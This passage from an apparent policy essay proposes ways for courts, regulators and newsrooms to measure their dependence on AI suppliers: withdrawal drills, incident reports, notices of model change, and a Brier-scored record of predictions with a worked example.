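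An institution can set its own limit without predicting anything. A court might decide that losing any one supplier must never delay a bail decision by more than a day. The limit follows from the court's duty to the person in custody, and the court can test whether it stays within that limit.

### Drills, incident reports and notices of change

Three practical measures could cover much of what a slow index misses:

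| Measure | Most useful for | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal drill | Loss of service | Days | Doesn't show whether the tool's normal answers are right |
| Incident report | Recording real failures | Days or weeks | Covers only failures that someone noticed |
| Notice of a model change | Shared error | None, if it comes before the change | Doesn't show whether the new model is worse |

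In a withdrawal drill, an auditor could block a product in a randomly chosen half of an institution's offices for a week and compare them with the rest. Wu's results suggest that a half-day drill could miss delays that appear two days later. Staff should know that drills happen but not when, and the auditor should exempt urgent matters such as bail. The auditor would count late tasks and ask what staff used instead, including any personal accounts.

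A harder drill would withdraw a base model instead of one product, and the vendors would have to cooperate. If a regulator and the court that reviews its decisions took part in the same week, the drill could also show whether both fell behind on the same cases.

Incident reports need a common format. Wu began with 8,189 reports, many of them duplicates. One company opened 35 hourly tickets for a single outage in July 2026, so a simple count would have made it look far less reliable than it was. Suppliers can't report what happened inside a court or newsroom, so those institutions should record which work stopped, for how long, what staff did instead and which cases the outage affected. They should also report serious wrong answers.

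Notices of change should come first, because they take little effort and researchers can use them to decide when to repeat their tests. The new federal contract clause lets contractors judge which changes are harmful enough to report. A better clause would require notice before every change of base model or host, including the old and new names and the date of the change. Vendors might be unable to give advance notice if a government banned a model overnight, so institutions would still need drills for their most critical uses.

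### A record of predictions

People would have more reason to trust an index if it correctly predicted results that nobody knew yet. Before each round of drills, researchers should record the probability that each institution will miss a critical deadline. Before each test with planted errors, they should predict how many of the errors both institutions in each pair will miss. An independent archive could hold time-stamped copies of the predictions and release them later, so that they don't guide attackers to the weakest institutions.

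One way to score the drill predictions is the Brier score:

average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a missed deadline and 0 otherwise, and a lower score is better. Suppose 100 institutions each do two drills a year, and 40 of the 200 drills end in a missed deadline. Someone who predicted 20% for every drill would score 0.16. Now suppose the index gives 50 drills a probability of 50% and the other 150 a probability of 10%, and that 25 drills in the first group and 15 in the second end in a missed deadline. The index would score 0.13, so it would have added some information.

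Researchers should score simpler measures the same way. If a count of suppliers predicted the results as well as the full table of weighted AI use, institutions could skip building the table.

An index that predicts the results of drills well could still miss a real joint failure. To test whether it can foresee one, researchers would have to define joint failure in advance and record every alarm, every failure and every quarter with neither. An alarm can prompt institutions to fix the problem, so that no failure follows and the alarm looks false. Auditors could run a drill straight after each alarm, before anyone had changed supplier, to check whether the institutions were as vulnerable as the index implied.
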